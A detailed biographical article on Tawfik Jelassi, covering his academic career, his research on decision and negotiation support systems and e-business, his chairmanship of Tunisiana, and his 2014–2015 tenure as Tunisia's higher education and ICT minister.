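# Tawfik Jelassi: professor of information systems, Tunisian minister and UNESCO official

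## Education, university posts and company roles

Tawfik Jelassi (born in Monastir in 1957) is a Tunisian professor of information systems who has taught at business schools in the United States, France, Spain and Switzerland. He was a minister in Tunisia's transitional government in 2014 and 2015. In July 2021 he became Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO named Mariya Gabriel his successor in January 2026, but many web pages still list him in the post.

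Information systems is the academic study of how organisations design, use and profit from computer systems, and it usually belongs to business schools rather than computer science departments. A computer scientist might look for a faster way to search a database of orders, while an information systems researcher would want to know whether the database helps the purchasing manager buy better and whether the company earns back what it paid. The field now extends well beyond purchasing and accounts. *Information Systems Major*, a doctoral brochure from the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, where Jelassi held his first post as a professor, lists healthcare computing, crowdfunding, cybersecurity and social media among the faculty's research areas.

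In his last academic post before UNESCO, Jelassi worked largely in executive education, which consists of short business-school courses for working managers, usually without a degree. He worked on both open courses, where managers from any company can buy a place, and courses designed for a single client.

### Studies in Tunis, Paris and New York

In 1978 Jelassi received a higher diploma in computer information systems from the Higher Institute of Management in Tunis and left for France. At the University of Paris-Dauphine he earned a master's degree in applied computer science in 1980 and, a year later, a *diplôme d'études approfondies*, the postgraduate diploma that French students then took before a doctorate. *Dr. Tawfik JELASSI*, a page from aivancity, the French school of artificial intelligence where he became a visiting professor in 2020, includes a CV that gives 1982 as the end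 of his time at Dauphine. That may be when he left Paris, since the same CV lists him as starting at New York University that year.

Jelassi completed his doctorate at New York University in 1985, and it is the best documented of his degrees. He worked there as a research assistant and instructor from 1982 to 1984, and two working papers from those years survive in the university's archive. *Database Approach for Multiple-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Jelassi, Jarke and Checroun, 1983) lists "Mohamed Tawfik Jelassi" at the Graduate School of Business Administration, later renamed Stern, and Alain Checroun at a computing research centre at Paris-Dauphine, so Jelassi was still working with someone from his old university. *Designing a Generalized Multiple Criteria Decision Support System* (Jelassi, Jarke and Stohr, 1984) gives the same New York address in June 1984. The title pages of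 both papers date from his years at the university, whereas his employers and hosts compiled the biographies decades later.

The biographies differ only in how they name the subject of his doctorate. The International Telecommunication Union's *Tawfik Jelassi* (2023) gives it as "Management Information Systems", while the faculty profile *Tawfik Jelassi* from IMD, the Swiss business school where he later taught, has "information systems". The longer name is a common alternative for the same field.

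### Indiana, INSEAD, Sophia Antipolis and Granada

Jelassi joined Indiana University's business school as an assistant professor in 1984, a year before he finished his doctorate. He stayed until 1988 and joined INSEAD, the business school at Fontainebleau, south of Paris, in 1989. He later led its technology management teaching staff.

Biographies differ on Jelassi's title at INSEAD. IMD (2021), announcing his departure for UNESCO, described him as associate professor and "coordinator" of the technology management department. An earlier biography at The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, uses nearly the same words. The business school Católica Lisbon lists him as associate professor and "head", and aivancity as "professor and head". The Broadband Commission's *Dr. Tawfik Jelassi*, which dates from his UNESCO years, gives the most senior title, "Professor & Chairman".

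Coordinator, head and chairman could all be titles for the same job, which typically involves assigning courses, leading the hiring of new colleagues in the subject and representing the group to the dean. Associate professor and full professor, however, are different ranks. IMD and Católica Lisbon both give the lower one, and business schools have good reason to be exact about academic ranks, so "associate professor" is the safer reading. "Professor" is more loose than false, since many people use it for academics of any rank.

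From 1994 to 1996 he was professor of information technology and director of the MBA programme at the Theseus Institute in Sophia Antipolis, a technology park near Nice. An MBA director is normally responsible for a single degree, including its admissions, curriculum and teaching staff. From 1996 to 2000 he held a broader post as dean of academic affairs at the Euro-Arab Management School in Granada, a job that usually covers teaching across a whole school.

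The dates for Indiana, Theseus and Granada come from a profile that the Tunisian magazine Leaders published on 26 January 2014, three days before he took office as a minister. Leaders (2014) listed Tawfik Jelassi among its own contributors in the issue it published the following month, and the profile is closer to an official CV than to independent reporting. This connection is no reason to think the dates are wrong, and they fit the New York papers.

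Independent reporting also contains errors. In an April 2014 interview, *A Conversation With Tunisia's New Higher-Education Minister*, Al-Fanar Media, a site that covers Arab universities, introduced him as a professor with a 35-year career, "mainly" at Indiana and INSEAD. He spent four years at Indiana and about five at INSEAD, compared with thirteen at the Paris engineering school where he worked from 2000. A 35-year career would also have begun in 1979, when he was still a student. He gave a lower figure in Times Higher Education's *The scholar given a year to save Tunisia* (2016), saying he had been a university professor for 30 years when he joined the government. That would date his career from 1984, when he was at Indiana.

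### Dean at the École des Ponts

In 2000 Jelassi became professor of information technology and e-business at the École nationale des ponts et chaussées, an old and selective engineering school in Paris that also ran management degrees. E-business is a company's use of the internet and mobile networks to deal with customers, suppliers and staff. He was also dean there, and this is the longest post of his career.

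Times Higher Education and Católica Lisbon call the unit he led the School of International Management, IMD calls it the Business School, and other sources describe him as dean of MBA programmes. All three descriptions probably refer to the same management school within an engineering school. Its dean would have handled budget, staff, admissions and partnerships abroad, and would also have had to make the case for management teaching at an institution that mainly trains engineers. He did not head the École des Ponts as a whole, although the Broadband Commission biography's description of him as "Dean at Ecole Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées" could suggest that he did.

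IMD gives 2013 as the end of his deanship, while aivancity gives 2014. Jelassi told Times Higher Education that Mehdi Jomaa, the prime minister designate, telephoned him on Christmas Day 2013 to offer him a ministry, and the magazine described Jelassi as leaving a job in France to accept. If so, the two dates are only a few weeks apart.

Jelassi also held several smaller appointments while keeping his post in France. The Tunisian business magazine Managers lists him as a visiting professor at Harvard Business School in 1990 and again in 2010, and as an honorary professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi from 2004 to 2006. In 2004 he also sat on the board of a college of European studies at the Sorbonne, and from 2008 to 2013 he was on the supervisory board of a Franco-Chinese engineering and management school in Shanghai. These appointments suggest that he was well connected some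 time before he entered politics, and the magazine Jeune Afrique had already published a portrait of him in May 2009.

### Chairman of Tunisiana and director of a bank

In February 2011, while still dean in Paris, Jelassi became chairman of the board of Tunisiana, a Tunisian mobile operator later renamed Ooredoo Tunisia. He held both posts for almost three years, an overlap that is easy to miss because biographies tend to list his posts one after another.

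On 6 January 2011, the Qatari telecom group Qtel and a Tunisian firm, Princesse Holding, completed their purchase of Egyptian company Orascom Telecom's half of Tunisiana for 1.2 billion dollars. According to the companies' press release, Al Bawaba's *Qtel finalizes partnership in Tunisiana* (2011), the deal raised the share of Qtel's subsidiary Wataniya from 50 to 75 per cent and gave Princesse the other 25 per cent. It also made Princesse's owner, Mohamed Sakher El Materi, chairman of Tunisiana. El Materi was the son-in-law of Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali.

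Eight days later Ben Ali fled the country. By February, The National reported, Qtel's chief executive was saying that the Tunisian government was "reviewing" the Princesse stake. A new board took over that month with Jelassi as chairman. The state then seized the stake. A Reuters report from June, TradeArabia's *Qtel to boost stake in Tunisiana* (2011), reported the seizure and said that a planned listing on the Tunis stock exchange appeared to have been delayed and that Qtel was already looking to buy more of the company. Zawya (2011) also reported Qtel's plans and noted that El Materi had been chairman. Jelassi therefore took over a post that a member of the fallen ruling family had held only weeks before, at a company controlled by one foreign owner and with a quarter of its shares in dispute.

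A chairman in this position represents the company to the government and presides over the board, which approves strategy and accounts. A chief executive ran Tunisiana and reported to Qtel in Qatar. When Qtel replaced Yves Gaultier with Kenneth Campbell in November 2011, it stated in Al Bawaba's *Senior management change at Qtel Group's Tunisiana* (2011) that Campbell would report to the group's chief executive, Nasser Marafih. This suggests that Jelassi had a smaller part in the operator's daily business than the title "Chairman of Ooredoo Tunisia" might imply.

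Telecompaper's *Qtel pledges investment in Tunisia*, a short trade-press item, places Jelassi at a meeting between Qtel's leaders and Hamadi Jebali, who became prime minister in December 2011. Qtel promised to keep investing, and local media reported Jebali as saying that the state would soon invite bids for 3G (mobile internet) licences. The item independently confirms Jelassi's chairmanship. It also complicates the portrait in Times Higher Education, in which he watches the revolution and its aftermath, including Jebali's appointment, from Paris. Although he lived abroad, he chaired one of Tunisia's main telecom companies and had met the prime minister.

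The CV at aivancity ends the chairmanship in 2014, the year he entered the government with responsibility for, among other things, telecommunications.

In July 2013 he also joined the board of the Banque Nationale Agricole, a commercial bank listed on the Tunis stock exchange. In its accounts for that year, the bank reported capital of 160 million dinars and 158 local branches under 16 regional offices. He had been a director for about six months when he became a minister, and the bank does not appear in his IMD and UNESCO-era biographies. The source for the July 2013 date is again the Leaders profile.

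### IMD and the Orchestrating Winning Performance programme

After his year in government, Jelassi joined IMD in Lausanne in 2015 as professor of strategy and technology management, rather than returning to the École des Ponts. He stayed until June 2021 at the school, which focuses largely on executive education. IMD lists open courses he taught there, including one for company boards and one for senior executives. It also lists many clients for whom he taught or directed tailored courses, including Unilever, Bayer, Huawei and the Agricultural Bank of China. Other clients included the telecom operators Turkcell, Axiata and Telecom Malaysia, for whom his experience as a former chairman of Tunisiana would have been relevant.

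He also drew on his year as a minister in his strategies for managers under pressure, which were set out in L'Économiste Maghrébin (2017). He advised them, for instance, to set clear short-term goals within a long-term strategy. His fixed term as minister had given the work a useful urgency at first, but towards the end officials who disliked a change could slow it by delaying decisions.

His main management job at the school was co-directing Orchestrating Winning Performance (OWP) from 2016. OWP is IMD's largest executive programme, with over 600 participants a year. It was already two decades old when he took it on, and 2021 was its 27th year. The programme ran in Lausanne and at a second site in Asia, first Singapore and later Dubai.

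The pandemic made that model unworkable, since a course of this kind depends on managers flying in to spend time with each other as well as with the teachers. IMD credited Jelassi, who was co-directing OWP, with a leading part in turning it into a fully virtual programme. The credit comes from his employer's farewell announcement, and such announcements tend to be generous. It gives no separate attendance figure for the online version and does not report what participants thought of it, so how well the online version worked is unclear.

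IMD expected him to keep appearing in some of its courses after he moved to UNESCO, "schedule permitting", which may be why Católica Lisbon describes him as holding both posts at once. The same page gives his UNESCO title as "Deputy Director-General", a different and more senior position. The error may come from French, in which his actual title was *sous-directeur général*.

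## Research on decision support, case studies and the e-business textbook

The two surviving working papers from Jelassi's student years in New York are about decision support systems. These programs help a person choose between options by combining data about them, a method for comparing them and a screen for trying out changes. A simple example is a spreadsheet that ranks flats by rent, size and distance from work, and re-ranks them when the user gives rent more weight.

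Jelassi and colleagues published the second of these papers in a journal in 1985. They were interested in choices where several criteria conflict, and they favoured interactive programs because people learn about a problem as they compare options. Jelassi's doctoral thesis of the same year, *An Extended Relational Database for Generalized Multiple Criteria Decision Support Systems*, dealt with the database side of this work, including how to reduce thousands of stored records to a short table of options and criteria.

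### MEDIATOR and software for negotiators

A negotiation support system does a similar job for people who have to agree with each other. Foroughi and Jelassi defined it in 1990 as a group decision system that supports the negotiating parties, "and possibly a human mediator", in reaching an agreement. Carmel, Herniter and Nunamaker quoted this definition in their study of contract talks in an electronic meeting room, but preferred a broader one that includes people and procedures as well as hardware, software and data.

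The broader definition suits the system Jelassi had already helped to design in New York, because that system relies heavily on a human mediator. Jarke, Jelassi and Shakun (1985) explained the design in *MEDIATOR* with the example of a couple choosing one car from ten models, where one wants it mainly for business trips and the other mainly for the city. A journal version of the paper followed in 1987.

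Each of them starts alone at a personal computer. The city driver limits the search to cars under 4.8 metres long, excludes the "GTI" sports versions and asks the program to calculate space by multiplying length by width. This driver doesn't care about small differences between versions of a model, so the program merges them. Two versions of the Volvo 244, which use 16.9 and 12.5 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, become a single Volvo that uses 14.7 litres.

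Next come preferences. The driver judges a small sample of cars, and an existing program called PREFCALC works out a curve for each criterion, giving the value of every level of price, space and so on to that driver. A car's total score, or utility, is the sum of its values on the separate curves:

u(car) = u₁(fuel consumption) + u₂(space) + u₃(price) + u₄(top speed)

The highest point on each curve is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. If one driver has no interest in top speed, its weight is zero.

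The mediator then combines the two private tables into a joint one. This is hard because people can use the same word for different things. Both drivers had listed "consumption", but the city driver meant a standard figure and the business driver meant consumption on the motorway. MEDIATOR compares the definitions behind the names, which reveals such misunderstandings before the bargaining starts. The couple settled on consumption at 120 kilometres an hour.

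At this point the business driver's favourite is an Opel and the city driver's is a Mercedes. One way to a compromise is for both to lengthen their lists of acceptable cars one at a time until the lists overlap, which happens at the third car, the Opel. The mediator can also ask for the "maxmin" solution. The program rescales each driver's scores so that the favourite gets 1 and the least-liked car gets 0, takes the lower of the two scores for every car, and picks the car whose lower score is highest. Four of the ten cars are enough to show how it works:

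| Car | Business driver | City driver | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opel | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Peugeot 505 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mercedes 230 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Volvo 244 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The couple may also change their minds after seeing each other's curves and talking. In another version of the story they do, and the Opel comes first for both. But the city driver refuses to buy it because he or she has never had anything to do with an Opel, so the business driver proposes the Peugeot. The city driver then realises that the table omits a preference for German cars and adds it with a weight of 0.1. On the city driver's scale, this raises the Mercedes to 0.70 and lowers the Peugeot to 0.57. The maxmin rule still selects the Opel, or the Peugeot if the Opel is ruled out. The business driver points out that the Mercedes would mean a drop to 0.45, and the city driver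 gives in.

The example is a good argument for the joint table, which gave the couple something specific to argue about. It is weaker evidence that the system improves agreements, because students and faculty played the scenarios and Jarke and colleagues did not compare them with couples who negotiated without the system. The maxmin rule also depends on honest answers. If the city driver had falsely scored every car except the Mercedes below 0.22, the rule would have selected the Mercedes.

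Jarke and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They assumed that the parties want a quick decision as well as a good one for themselves, which they thought was usually true inside an organisation but not necessarily elsewhere. They gave arms control as an example of a hard case, because the two sides may not agree on the facts or on which weapons are up for discussion. In such a case, MEDIATOR would let each side work from its own data.

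Later research on negotiation support systems was more encouraging. Wang, Lim and Koh report in *E-Negotiation Support Systems Overview* that experiments have found improvements in both the process and the outcome of negotiations. Those results are for these systems as a group, though, and don't show how well this design would have worked.

### Teaching cases: Brun Passot and Minitel

By the early 1990s Jelassi was writing about how companies used information systems, often in teaching cases. A teaching case describes a real organisation's situation. Students read it before class and then discuss it, usually from the point of view of the managers who had to decide what to do, which gives them practice in analysing problems with incomplete information. A case normally follows one organisation and has no comparison group, so it is not designed to prove that a decision caused a result.

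His best-documented case is about Brun Passot, a French family firm that sold office supplies. INSEAD's *Competing through EDI at Papeteries Brun Passot* (1993) won a 1992 case-writing award from the European Foundation for Management Development (EFMD), an association of business schools. EDI, or electronic data interchange, is the direct exchange of orders, invoices and similar documents between companies' computers in an agreed format.

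*Competing Through EDI at Brun-Passot* (Jelassi and Figon, 1994) presented the case to researchers in the journal *MIS Quarterly*. In 1982 Brun-Passot launched Bureautel, which let customers order through Minitel, the French network of home and office terminals. It added a service for personal computers in 1986 because large customers had requested it. In 1989 it added an EDI service that connected customers to its own supply system.

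The figures appear in Alison's *A Visit to Brun Passot in France*, a course handout that draws on the article. In the early 1990s Brun Passot had 160 employees and offered 12,000 products to 6,000 customers. It put its investment in the systems at 550,000 francs and the running costs, which users' fees covered, at about 100,000 francs. By 1992, 40 per cent of its orders were electronic. The change freed 25 people to sell and visit customers, and the cost of managing stock fell by 7 per cent. Alison also writes that stock rose "9 to 16 times per year", which probably means the firm sold through its stock 16 times a year instead of 9. If so, an average item spent about 23 days in the warehouse rather than 41.

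Much of the benefit came from changing how customers bought supplies. From 1989 Brun Passot issued a card with a spending limit for each department of a customer's company. Staff could use the card to order supplies, though not to pay for them, without a purchase order or a manager's signature, while the company kept control of its budget. Ordering from a rival would have meant going back to the paperwork.

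The investment was about 0.2 per cent of the firm's 1992 sales of 254 million francs, and the 25 people were nearly a sixth of its staff, so the systems look like a bargain even if the firm's estimates were somewhat optimistic. The growth in sales is weaker evidence, because Alison measures it from 1970, when sales were 5 million francs, twelve years before Bureautel. It is also unclear how long the advantage could last, because competitors could use Minitel too. Jelassi (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange (EDI) at Leroy Merlin*, looked at a similar technology from the buyer's side. The do-it-yourself chain, with 59 stores and about 1,000 regular suppliers, adopted a shared industry standard, and Jelassi discussed the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

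Brun Passot could start early because the French state had already built the network. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* traces the network to the 1970s, when France had fewer than 7 million telephone lines for 47 million people and its leaders worried about American dominance in computing. Cats-Baril and Jelassi (1994), in *The French Videotex System Minitel*, attributed its success, where similar networks in other countries failed commercially, to a combination of technical choices, politics and the "deep pockets" of a state-owned telephone company. Sutherland (1991), in *Minitel*, credited the growth of new services mainly to the "kiosk" tariff, under which the telephone company billed users and passed on a share to the service provider. Sutherland already doubted the network's future, citing faster technological change and customers who resisted paying full price.

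Those doubts proved justified. The internet economy took off later in France than in the United States, Sweden or Britain, and according to *Technological national learning in France* many people blamed France Telecom's monopoly. Others thought Minitel, which closed in 2012, had helped by getting the French used to buying things online. Jelassi's textbook later reprinted a *Financial Times* article that gave both views. The 1994 study is therefore better as an explanation of how a government can start a network than as a model for running one over the long term.

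Jelassi won more prizes for his case writing. A biography from his IMD years, on the business-school course listing site Coursalytics, lists awards for research and case writing from the EFMD in five different years, the Society for Information Management and the Case Centre in four each, and the Brandon Hall Group in one. INSEAD's page confirms the 1992 award. Such prizes mostly reward cases for working well in the classroom, and are weaker evidence that a case gives a complete account of the company.

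That second question matters because case writers generally depend on a company's cooperation. The same biography lists cases on Turkcell, a client for which Jelassi taught at IMD, and on Ooredoo, whose Tunisian operator he had chaired. Such connections can give a writer better access to managers, but can also make it awkward to publish unflattering material.

### *Strategies for e-Business*

Many of the cases went into *Strategies for e-Business* (Jelassi and Enders, 2004), a textbook that combined chapters on strategy with cases that included Brun Passot, Minitel, Tesco and eBay. The two published a second edition in 2008, and Francisco Martínez-López, a professor of business administration at the University of Granada, joined them for the third in 2014. The fourth edition (Jelassi and Martínez-López, 2020), written without Enders, moved from Pearson to Springer and grew to 795 pages. By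 then the cases were mostly about established companies adapting to digital competition, such as the Singaporean bank DBS and the hotel group Accor.

The book's framework is a sequence of questions for a company that wants to do business online. Managers first examine laws, the economy, social habits and technology, and then analyse their industry using the "five forces" of the Harvard economist Michael Porter: rivalry, new entrants, substitute products, and the bargaining power of buyers and of suppliers. Next they ask which customers to serve, what value they can create for them, whether to compete on cost or on being different, and which activities the company should carry out itself. Most of these tools already existed, and the book adds an order in which to use them and examples from online business.

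Here, the value a company creates is the benefit to the customer minus the company's cost, and the company captures some of it as profit if the price is above the cost. Jelassi and Enders report that during the boom years Amazon spent about $16 on buying and shipping an average book, $8 on marketing and $1 on overhead, and sold it for $20. If a customer would have paid up to $27, Amazon created $2 of value, but the customer gained $7 and Amazon lost $5.

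Webvan, an American online grocer that collapsed in 2001, is a useful example for applying these steps. The book covers it in another reprinted *Financial Times* article. The market was huge, with a typical US household spending $5,000 a year on groceries, but the industry was unattractive because margins were low. The supermarket chain Kroger earned only 2.2 per cent on its sales. Customers could choose a half-hour delivery window, but the benefit was limited because Webvan did not deliver on the same day and somebody had to be at home.

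Webvan built its own distribution centres at $35 million each and opened nine, which ran at a fraction of their capacity. At Kroger's margin, a grocer would have to sell about $1.6 billion of groceries, a year's food shopping for roughly 320,000 households, to earn $35 million in profit. Tesco, by contrast, assembled online orders in its existing shops and built the world's largest online grocery business. The framework explains the difference well, and the most important decision was which activities to build from scratch.

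It is easier to apply with hindsight, however. Amazon was also losing money on its sales but survived. In the first edition, Jelassi and Enders warned that Google might lose its lead in search to Microsoft because users could switch so easily. The warning followed reasonably from their analysis of switching costs, but Google stayed far ahead for the next two decades. Their forecast for the industry as a whole was better. Drawing on the economist Carlota Perez, they compared the dot-com crash with Britain's railway crash of 1847, after which railway revenues tripled in five years, and suggested that the most productive period of online business might be about to begin.

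A broader objection is to planning itself. Jelassi and Enders say they take the "design view", in which managers set goals and plan deliberately, and they refer readers to its best-known critic, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. In the rival "experience view", strategies develop through adaptation and depend heavily on what a company already does. Webvan's case arguably supports the rival view, since the company planned to enter 26 markets within three years instead of learning from one or two cities first. Jelassi and Enders concede that there is no clear answer to how long-term a strategy can be when technology keeps changing, but they reply that a company should at least know what it loses by giving up a long-term strategy for flexibility.

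Most of the praise for the book appears on its covers. The marketing scholar Philip Kotler endorsed the third edition, by Jelassi, Enders and Martínez-López, citing mainly managers' lack of confidence in digital marketing. Such endorsements are weak evidence of quality because publishers choose them. The book's four editions in sixteen years are a better sign that it had a market.

Biographies disagree about how many books Jelassi has written. The Coursalytics biography lists six, with the 2014 edition as the latest, while IMD listed seven in 2021, including the 2020 edition. Católica Lisbon still lists six, along with more than ninety articles and conference papers. The higher figure probably counts the fourth edition as a new book.

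## Minister in Tunisia's transitional government, 2014–2015

Jelassi entered government because Tunisia's elected politicians had reached a deadlock. The Islamist party Ennahda had led the government since the election of October 2011, and its draft constitution had provoked large protests by describing women as "complementary to men". In 2013 assassins killed two opposition politicians. Khalil Kalai (2015), writing for the Arabic news site Noon Post, reports that two general strikes and stoppages at ports and bakeries followed, and that the trade union federation UGTT called in July for the government to step down.

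The UGTT, the employers' confederation UTICA, the Tunisian Human Rights League and the national lawyers' association, together known as the National Dialogue Quartet, then negotiated a way out of the crisis. Ennahda agreed to make way for a cabinet without party politicians, led by the engineer Mehdi Jomaa, which would govern until elections. The Jomaa government took office on 29 January 2014, three days after the new constitution was adopted. Tunisians elected a parliament and a president late that year, and the ministers left office in February 2015.

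The Quartet, not the Jomaa government, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015. The two were not always on good terms. In November 2014 the UGTT called a surprise transport strike because, Kalai writes, the government had broken agreements it had signed with the union.

### Recruitment

Jomaa called Jelassi on Christmas Day 2013, the first day of Jelassi's family holiday in Florida. Jelassi told Times Higher Education that he did not know Jomaa and that his family thought accepting would be "career suicide". Ministers would serve for one year on low pay and could not resign. Jomaa compared it to military service, which Jelassi had never done. Jelassi flew to Tunis to hear more and then accepted.

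Jomaa said he had interviewed 300 people for 28 posts. He called Jelassi's post a "custom-made job" because it put higher education, scientific research and ICT (computing, telecommunications and the internet) under one minister. Jelassi's CV covered all three fields and included the chairmanship of Tunisiana. Jelassi describes them as three ministries that had never been together, but his predecessor, Moncef Ben Salem, had already held higher education and research as one portfolio. Jomaa therefore merged two ministries, and the next government separated them again. Jelassi used the combined title when he signed an order on agricultural research laboratories, published in the official gazette (Journal Officiel de la République Tunisienne, 2014).

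Before taking office, Jelassi spent three weeks in an inner group of four future ministers who prepared the government's programme. Parliament then questioned the whole cabinet for 16 hours before its vote of confidence. Jelassi says he escaped serious criticism but saw one colleague in tears.

He also says that he belonged to no political party. In April 2014 he told Al-Fanar Media that no one in the cabinet did, adding, "So we're free to act." But this meant the ministers had no party in parliament to defend their reforms or to continue them after the election. He says several parties later tried to recruit him and he turned them down.

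### Graduates without jobs

Jelassi based his case for reform on unemployment. By his figures, 700,000 Tunisians were out of work, about half of them graduates, and the unemployment rate among graduates was over 31 per cent. Employers had thousands of vacancies but would not hire these graduates, and he concluded that universities were teaching the wrong skills.

The graduate unemployment rate is about right. The World Bank's *Projet d'enseignement supérieur pour l'employabilité* (2016), the appraisal for a loan to Tunisian universities, gives official 2014 rates of 40.8 per cent for women with degrees and 21.2 per cent for men. The total of 700,000 looks high. At the national unemployment rate of 13.3 per cent that the same document gives for 2013, it would imply a workforce of nearly 5.3 million. That seems large for a country of about 11 million people, including children, where only about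 a quarter of women were in the workforce.

Employers partly supported his explanation. In a 2012 survey cited by the World Bank, 70 per cent said that the engineers and other professionals available to them lacked the right qualifications. They complained mainly about languages, marketing and communication rather than technical knowledge. The admissions system made the problem worse by assigning most students to a subject according to their school-leaving marks, while the ministry's planners set the number of places without much regard to jobs. Subjects that were cheap to teach, such as philosophy, could grow more easily than engineering.

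But a lack of skills cannot fully explain graduate unemployment. Women graduates were almost twice as likely as men to be unemployed, and the World Bank doubted that the universities alone could account for the gap. About 45 per cent of young graduates wanted a public-sector job, and some may have preferred to wait for one. The economy was also growing too slowly to absorb the qualified people looking for work, so better courses could help graduates compete for jobs but would not create many by themselves.

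Jelassi called his answer to this last problem "education for self-employment". Students in every discipline would learn some management, technology and business planning, so that more of them could start companies. Tunisia had already added an entrepreneurship track to its degrees in 2009, and he wanted to go much further.

### Proposals, approvals and results

The proposals also included a business incubator at each university, where unemployed graduates could get free coaching and use of computers, and start-up finance from two state banks. Research institutes would have boards that included a business representative, and companies would pay for research they could not do themselves. Jelassi wanted more English teaching, because graduates were missing out on jobs in the Gulf, and was prepared to close courses whose graduates mostly ended up unemployed.

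He also wanted to shift power from his ministry to the universities. Most decisions about universities were made in the ministry, he told Al-Fanar Media, "and sometimes by the minister himself!" Under his plan, university presidents and deans would make these decisions, and the ministry would carry out random checks.

Some cabinet colleagues objected that an unelected minister lacked the legitimacy to make such sweeping changes, and that the changes would take far more than a year. Zawya (2014) reported similar criticism of the schools minister, Fathi Jarray, for launching major reforms just before an election. Jelassi replied to his colleagues that graduate unemployment was too serious to wait. That is a good reason to start, but it doesn't address how long the changes would take, and he later said that the government should have stayed on to finish its reforms.

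Career offices were the quickest to appear. In April 2014 Jelassi said that the ministry had begun to create one in each university, with help from a $95 million World Bank loan. He could take credit for pushing the work forward, though the loan predated his appointment.

For the larger reforms, he held workshops with university presidents, officials, student representatives and recruiters. According to Times Higher Education, the presidents eventually approved a package that included administrative and financial autonomy for every state university, easier rules for opening new universities, training for teachers, closer links between research centres and business, and more help for students seeking work. Their approval mattered because university staff had elected them since 2011, rather than the state choosing them as it had before the revolution. But the presidents could not change the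 law or the national budget.

L'Économiste maghrébin reported in 2014 that Jelassi's ministry was preparing a strategy for 2015–2025 to improve the quality of degrees and graduates' job prospects. The strategy was to be ready before the end of the year. Jelassi also cited the growth of private higher education, which by then had 55 institutions and 26,000 students.

The public debate on the reform opened on 16 June 2015, four months after Jelassi left office. Ben Kahla (2015), in *Réforme de l'enseignement supérieur et trappe de la mauvaise gouvernance universitaire*, described a document of about forty pages with five objectives and 321 actions, all due within five years. One passage still used the initials of Jelassi's combined ministry, which suggests that much of the text dated from his time as minister.

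Ben Kahla, a professor who had run a business school in Tunis, wrote scathingly that the ministry had practically subcontracted the reform to the university teachers' union, that most deans and directors had barely heard of it, and that nobody had settled who would do what or with what money. This is hard to reconcile with Jelassi's description of an inclusive process, although university presidents could have been closely involved while deans were not. More fundamentally, Ben Kahla argued that without performance indicators or any systematic tracking of graduates, autonomy could simply move favouritism from the ministry to the universities.

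In practice, autonomy came slowly. A 2008 law had created a legal status that gave universities more control over their money, but by December 2015 only the Virtual University of Tunis, a distance-learning institution, had obtained it. In L'Économiste maghrébin (2019), a later minister, Slim Khalbous, said that universities managed 90 per cent of the higher education and research budget, though managing a budget gives less autonomy than being free to decide how to spend it.

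Performance-based funding is more clearly linked to Jelassi's year in office. In 2010 the ministry had signed contracts with all thirteen universities that tied budgets to performance, but this stalled after the revolution. His ministry and the World Bank revived the idea at a workshop in October 2014, and it became part of the 70-million-dollar loan of 2016. The loan was also meant to support advisory boards that included employers, similar to what he had wanted for research institutes. By the end of 2024, the World Bank (2024) counted performance-based funding at five universities, more than 40 degree programmes linked to industry, and career centres among the project's results. Later ministers did most of this work. The two state banks are known only as a proposal.

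### The dispute over repeated years

Jelassi's hardest fight that year was over a rule he had inherited. University was free, and students who failed the end-of-year exams could repeat the year twice. After a third failure they had to leave, except in special circumstances such as a death in the family. Students demanded an automatic right to a third repeat. Jelassi refused because it would be illegal and would "cost the state a lot of money".

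The students had a stronger case than this suggests. Times Higher Education says they could enrol in any field, but the World Bank reports that only the strongest had a real choice and that changing course later was difficult. Some of those failing were probably stuck in subjects they had never wanted. They also had a lot to lose, since 52 per cent of graduates had jobs in 2010, compared with 41 per cent of people who had stopped at secondary school. But every extra year took teaching and money from a system already struggling to help those who passed.

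Jelassi says the students went on strike for three months and that a group of them then burst into his office and held him there. Some later began a hunger strike, and opposition politicians called for his replacement. He held out until there were threats of self-harm. A cabinet colleague called to say that he was right on the principle but that a death could bring down the government, and asked him to look for a compromise.

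He offered to let students who had narrowly failed repeat the year a third time, and to give the others places at a vocational training centre. The students accepted.

The students who had narrowly failed got everything they had asked for. The rest still had to leave university, but they had somewhere to go. The state avoided paying for unlimited repeats, and Jelassi kept some limit on them and was able to return to his reforms. However, he had conceded under pressure something he had called illegal, which could encourage others to try the same. It is unclear how many students were in each group, so the concession may have been large or small.

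Jelassi gave this account two years later, and the students might describe the strike and the scene in his office differently. The strike probably reached its most serious point after April 2014, because Jelassi did not mention it when he discussed campus unrest in an interview with Al-Fanar Media that month.

### The niqab and politics on campus

Another dispute, over face veils in universities, had begun before he took office. Under Ben Ali the state had banned religious dress in universities, and after the revolution more women began to wear the niqab, which covers the face. In November 2011 the arts faculty at Manouba, near Tunis, voted to ban it on campus. Human Rights Watch (2011) reported that a group of protesters that grew to about 100 interrupted classes there and stopped students from taking exams.

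According to Jelassi, the Ennahda-led government had allowed the niqab in classrooms but not in exams. He announced a stricter rule that banned it in classrooms, lecture halls and exam rooms but allowed it elsewhere on campus. He said that examiners needed to check who was taking the exam and that many courses gave marks for class participation. He insisted that he was talking about how a university works, not about Islam.

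Supporters of a ban also argued that a covered face makes it harder for people to know and deal with each other. Several Tunisian rights groups replied that wearing the niqab was a matter of personal freedom and that the state should protect a woman's right to do so. There are also practical objections to Jelassi's reasons. A female member of staff can check a student's face in private before an exam, and a student can speak in class with her face covered. His argument about participation is weakest for large lectures, where teachers rarely mark participation.

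The ban on the niqab had reached the courts in 2011, in a case against the arts faculty in Sousse. The faculty had refused to enrol Marwa al-Saadi, who wore the niqab but was willing to show her face to a woman. The Administrative Court declined to suspend the refusal in December 2011. On 3 December 2014, while Jelassi was in office, it annulled the refusal because no law authorised the ban. Legal Agenda welcomed the ruling as a defence of the right to education.

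The ruling did not concern Jelassi's rule, which was much narrower than a refusal to let a student enrol. In an earlier opinion, the same court had also accepted that deans could regulate the niqab to keep a university working properly. But if such a restriction needs a law, a minister's announcement may not be enough, and Jelassi's rule could have been vulnerable to a similar challenge.

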